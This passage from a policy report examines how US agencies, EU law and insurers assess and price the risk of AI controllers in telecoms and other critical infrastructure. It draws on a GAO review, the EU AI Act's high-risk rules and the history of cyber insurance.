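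Despite these weaknesses, Jackson and colleagues suggest that models may be useful if they rank precautions the same way, even when their estimates of total damage differ greatly. Suppose the invented operator can afford either backup power for its links, which would halve the chance that recovery fails in a storm, or better rollback software, which would cut that program's failure rate from 2% to 1%. If the chance that recovery fails in a storm is anywhere from 20% to 80%, backup power would prevent between 0.2 and 0.7 long blackouts a year, and the software fewer than 0.04. The engineers can therefore recommend backup power without knowing the exact chance, provided that it would halve the failures. They can test part of that assumption by cutting the mains supply to a few links on a calm day.

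## How operators, regulators and insurers assess the risk in practice

The hypothetical operator's engineers could use rough numbers to rank two precautions. When US federal agencies assessed AI in critical infrastructure in early 2024, none of them estimated both how likely a failure was and how much harm it would do, so they could not rank precautions in this way.

### Seventeen assessments and no level of risk

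An executive order of October 2023 gave nine agencies 90 days to assess AI risks in the infrastructure they oversee, including communications, energy and water. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, then checked whether each of the 17 assessments included six basic activities. The table shows the results from GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

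| Activity | Assessments that did it fully | The rest |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the method | 15 | 2 did it partly |
| List the uses of AI | 17 | – |
| Identify the risks, including likelihood and impact | 0 | 16 did it partly, 1 not at all |
| Measure the level of risk | 0 | None measured both probability and harm |
| List precautions | 16 | 1 listed none |
| Match precautions to risks | 0 | 7 did it partly, 10 not at all |

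Only one assessment gave the likelihood of any risk. Without a level of risk, the agencies had no basis for deciding which precautions mattered most. One assessment discussed using AI to configure and operate network infrastructure, which is also the invented controller's job. It mentioned "multiple strategies" for keeping the network reliable but did not name them.

The agencies blamed the deadline, the pace of change and a lack of data. Officials at CISA, the cybersecurity agency that coordinated the work, expected that historical data might remain scarce. But most agencies followed guidance that did not call for likelihoods or levels of risk. The review is therefore weaker evidence for the sceptics than it first appears, because agencies that did not estimate the risk may still have been able to. GAO also defined likelihood as the probability that a threat can exploit a weakness, which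 suits an attack better than a controller's own mistake.

CISA issued a better template in August 2024, with room for percentages or rankings, but GAO found that it still did not fully cover likelihood. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, the month the second round of assessments was due. The government then paused work on sector assessments while it reviewed its infrastructure policy. GAO's recommendation to fix the guidance was still open in July 2026, and GAO's status page lists an estimated completion date of 31 March 2027.

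AI developers have more data on their own systems, but outside reviewers have found similar gaps. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, graded seven leading developers and found that only three reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale harm, such as help with biological or cyber attacks. In the same month the French non-profit SaferAI rated developers' risk management, and none did better than "weak". SaferAI's staff helped to devise the six-step method for quantifying AI risk, so its criteria favour companies that quantify. Both reviews also relied heavily on what companies had made public, and a company may have risk estimates that it does not publish.

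Ziosi and colleagues conclude that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. Enríquez (2025), in *An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach*, blames a "checklist placebo", in which managers without technical training fill in forms and coloured charts even though data scientists in the same organisation already measure uncertainty when they train and test models. Enríquez draws on experience and earlier critics but has no survey to support the claim. The US assessments fit the description, since nearly all listed uses and precautions and none measured the risk. A network operator could avoid the problem by having the engineers who run the controller's tests also write its risk assessment.

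### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that supply "high-risk" systems, including safety components of critical digital infrastructure, to estimate and evaluate the risks of normal use and foreseeable misuse. They must also test the systems, keep records and report serious incidents.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review (2026). One reason was that the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline (2025, updated October 2026) records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the others.

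Even then, the duties may not apply to most network AI. The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) for consultation in May. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's briefing, *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a system must meet three conditions to be classed as high-risk under the draft: it is a safety component, its use concerns the running of the infrastructure, and the government has designated the organisation using it as a "critical entity". A safety component must directly protect the infrastructure against physical harm or damage. Systems that only improve performance, efficiency or cost do not count, nor do systems used solely for cybersecurity.

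For digital infrastructure, the draft's example of a high-risk system is a program that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. The European Commission lists trouble-ticket management, network optimisation and network load prediction as examples without a direct safety function. The four main uses of machine learning in networks would therefore normally fall outside the high-risk category: radio tuning, path computation, agents that handle trouble reports, and detectors that only look for attacks.

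A system in use before December 2027 is also exempt unless its design changes significantly or a public authority uses it. Even if the invented controller counted as a safety component, the operator would need to know whether monthly retraining is a significant design change.

Companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models, such as the language model inside a network agent, have a separate duty. They can follow a voluntary code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to estimate the probability and severity of harm from each "systemic" risk, including large-scale cyberattacks and loss of control over the model. They can express the estimate as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution, in words or in numbers, so a developer could comply by calling a risk "moderate" if it had used suitable methods to reach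 that judgement.

The code also requires a developer to assign four roles, which the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists as overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. Management must give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. The developer assesses the model and not the permissions that an operator gives it, so this work does not give the operator a failure rate for its own agent.

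### Whether network AI should count as high-risk

Telecoms companies have argued for a narrow high-risk category since the EU first proposed the AI Act. GSMA and ETNO, the trade associations for mobile operators and for European telecoms companies, asked lawmakers in their *GSMA ETNO position paper on AI regulation* (2021) to judge each system by its context and intended purpose. Two years later, GSMA and ETNO (2023) told BEREC that the industry's AI systems should not "as a rule" be in the high-risk category. GSMA's *Policy Guide EU AI Act* (2024) accepts that safety components of critical digital infrastructure belong in that category, except those that are purely accessory to human decisions.

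The industry argues, with good reason, that rules should not cover every program in a network. A program that forecasts the next day's traffic for a planning team cannot cut off service to a town, but such a broad rule would require the same paperwork for it as for a controller that acts on its own. Telecom law already requires operators to report large outages, whatever the cause. Heavy requirements that apply only to machine-learning software could encourage an operator to keep an older program that fails more often.

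The first argument for a high-risk classification is the harm a failure could cause. The European Commission explains that failures of critical infrastructure can endanger lives and disrupt social and economic activity, and a mobile blackout can do both by stopping emergency calls. The Dutch regulator's study also supports the classification, since it scored self-organising networks near the top of most of its scales. High-risk status would also require suppliers to document their tests and report serious incidents, which would provide some of the evidence that is now missing.

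The draft guidelines mostly favour the industry because they classify systems by purpose, which is a poor guide to the harm a system can do. The hypothetical controller is meant to make the network more efficient, but it could disconnect a region of 2 million people. For roads, the draft treats a program that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk, but not one that only provides information about traffic flow. A similar distinction between network programs that act and those that only advise would address much of the industry's objection while still covering the controller.

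Under the amended EU AI Act, a component qualifies as a safety component if it fulfils a safety function or if its failure "endangers the health and safety of persons or property", according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The second condition could cover a network controller whose failure stops emergency calls. However, the EU states in the same regulation that it changed the definition because the old one risked including too many systems, so a regulator may well read the new one narrowly.

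The two sides also disagree about timing. Connect Europe (formerly ETNO) and GSMA (2025) asked for the high-risk rules to start one year after the standards are available. Most standards were unfinished in October 2026, so companies will probably have less than a year with the full set before December 2027.

### How insurers price a risk with few claims

An insurer has to estimate a risk before it can sell a policy. For a common risk, such as car accidents, it divides the total paid in past claims by the number of policies to get an average cost, then adds its expenses and a margin. For a new risk, it has few or no claims, so it starts from an engineering estimate or a comparable product and charges extra for the uncertainty.

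Suppose the hypothetical operator wants $50 million of cover against a region-wide failure. At the vendor's figure of one failure in 100 million changes, the chance of a claim is about 4% a year, so the average cost is $2 million a year. But the insurer thinks there is a one in ten chance that the vendor's figure is badly wrong and the true chance of a claim is 30% a year. That raises the average chance to 6.6% and the average cost to $3.3 million a year.

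That extra charge can fall quickly. If five operators with similar controllers buy the policy and none makes a claim in the first year, the insurer's suspicion should drop from 10% to about 2%, and the average cost should fall to $2.3 million. This assumes that the five controllers fail independently and the vendor has not changed the software.

The insurer must also hold enough money to pay claims in a bad year, and investors expect a return on that money. The table shows how this affects the price when 100 operators each buy $50 million of cover and have a known 4% chance of a claim. It assumes an 8% return on the money held beyond the average claims.

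| | Operators fail independently | All fail together or not at all |
|---|---|---|
| Average claims per year | $200 million | $200 million |
| Money needed to pay claims in 99% of years | $450 million | $5 billion |
| Yearly cost of the extra money | $20 million | $384 million |
| Price per operator, before expenses | $2.2 million | $5.8 million |

Each operator is equally risky in both columns, but the price in the second is more than two and a half times as high. Operators could fail together if they all used the same vendor's controller and received the same faulty update.

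Insurers can reduce such exposure in several ways. A coverage limit caps the payout, a deductible leaves the first part of each loss with the customer, and an exclusion removes a type of loss from the policy. With a limit of $10 million, for example, an operator would bear $40 million of a $50 million loss. Limits therefore leave the operator exposed to the rare, severe losses that it is least able to estimate.

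A performance guarantee is narrower and easier to price. The reinsurer Munich Re has offered one for AI since 2018. The insurer examines the model and its test results, the vendor promises its customers a level of performance, and the insurer pays if the model falls short. Suppose a traffic detector classifies 97% of 1,000 test cases correctly, and the vendor guarantees 95%. If live traffic resembles the test cases, the chance that the detector's true accuracy is below 95% is well under 1%. Nearly all of the insurer's risk therefore comes from distribution shift, which the test results do not measure, so the insurer has to judge how much the traffic is likely to change.

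Such a guarantee covers average performance, so the controller could make 99.999% of its changes correctly, meet any guarantee of this kind and still black out a region.

### Exclusions and new policies

In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that three insurers, AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley, had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI-related liabilities. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that point. Berkley's wording was especially broad and would exclude claims from almost any use of AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, prepared optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. Verisk's exclusions would probably apply to an agent built on a language model, but perhaps not to a radio controller that outputs only antenna settings.

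Other insurers were starting to sell cover. In April 2025 the start-up Armilla, working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, launched a policy that pays for losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. The policy might cover losses from a chatbot whose share of correct answers fell from 95% to 85%. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, although one of its sources said the amount was much lower. Even $300 million would be small compared with the multibillion-dollar claims that AI companies could face.

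Insurers can exclude AI from ordinary liability policies and sell separate cover for it without contradiction. An ordinary policy may cover AI losses only because its drafters did not consider them, in which case the insurer collects no premium for them. Selling separate cover lets the insurer examine the system and charge for the risk. An exclusion may therefore mean only that the insurer has not priced the risk, rather than that the risk is high.

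Insurers can also refuse cover because they fear simultaneous losses. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company whose agent went wrong, but not 10,000 losses at once from a single mistake. The second column of the table covers this risk. A refusal on these grounds gives information about how many customers share a system, but almost none about how often the system fails.

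For the same reason, an operator should not treat a price as a probability. In the second column, paying $5.8 million for $50 million of cover suggests a 12% chance of a claim, three times the true figure. Prices can also understate the risk, for example when insurers compete for customers in a growing market. Differences between quotes are probably more informative than the size of any one quote. If an insurer offers identical cover for two controllers but charges twice as much for one, the operator has good reason to ask why. The insurer may have found something that makes that controller riskier, or more of its other customers may use it.

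### The early years of cyber insurance

Insurers faced a similar lack of data when they began to cover losses from hacking in the late 1990s. A conservative forecast in 2002 put the worldwide market at $2.5 billion by 2005, but in 2008 it was about a fifth of that. Researchers at the RAND Corporation later examined the pricing documents that US insurers had filed with state regulators. Some insurers had little or no claims data and had based their prices on competitors' rates, other kinds of insurance or their own staff's judgement.

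From 2015 to 2019, US insurers paid out an average of 42% of the premiums on stand-alone cyber policies in claims and legal costs, according to the rating agency Fitch. In 2020, as ransomware attacks spread, the share rose to 73%. By the last quarter of 2021, US clients of the broker Marsh were paying an average of 130% more for cyber cover than a year earlier. Insurers also reduced their limits for some industries and began to require precautions such as a second login step. The share paid out fell back to about 43% in 2022.

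Five years of claims data predicted the sixth year's claims poorly because attackers had changed their methods. With AI, the insured software changes too, so claims data may become outdated even faster.

A second problem was that some old policies did not make clear whether they covered cyber losses. When the NotPetya malware spread around the world in 2017, the drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under property policies that did not clearly exclude such an attack. Its insurers argued that an exclusion for acts of war applied, and the dispute lasted until a settlement in January 2024. From 2020, Lloyd's required its insurers to state clearly in property policies whether they covered cyber losses. With the AI exclusions of 2025 and 2026, insurers are trying to settle the same question for AI before a large claim arrives.

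Ordinary software has already caused the kind of loss that insurers fear most from AI. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Parametrix, which models such outages for insurers, estimated that the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion. It expected cyber insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of that, because many companies had high deductibles and low policy limits.
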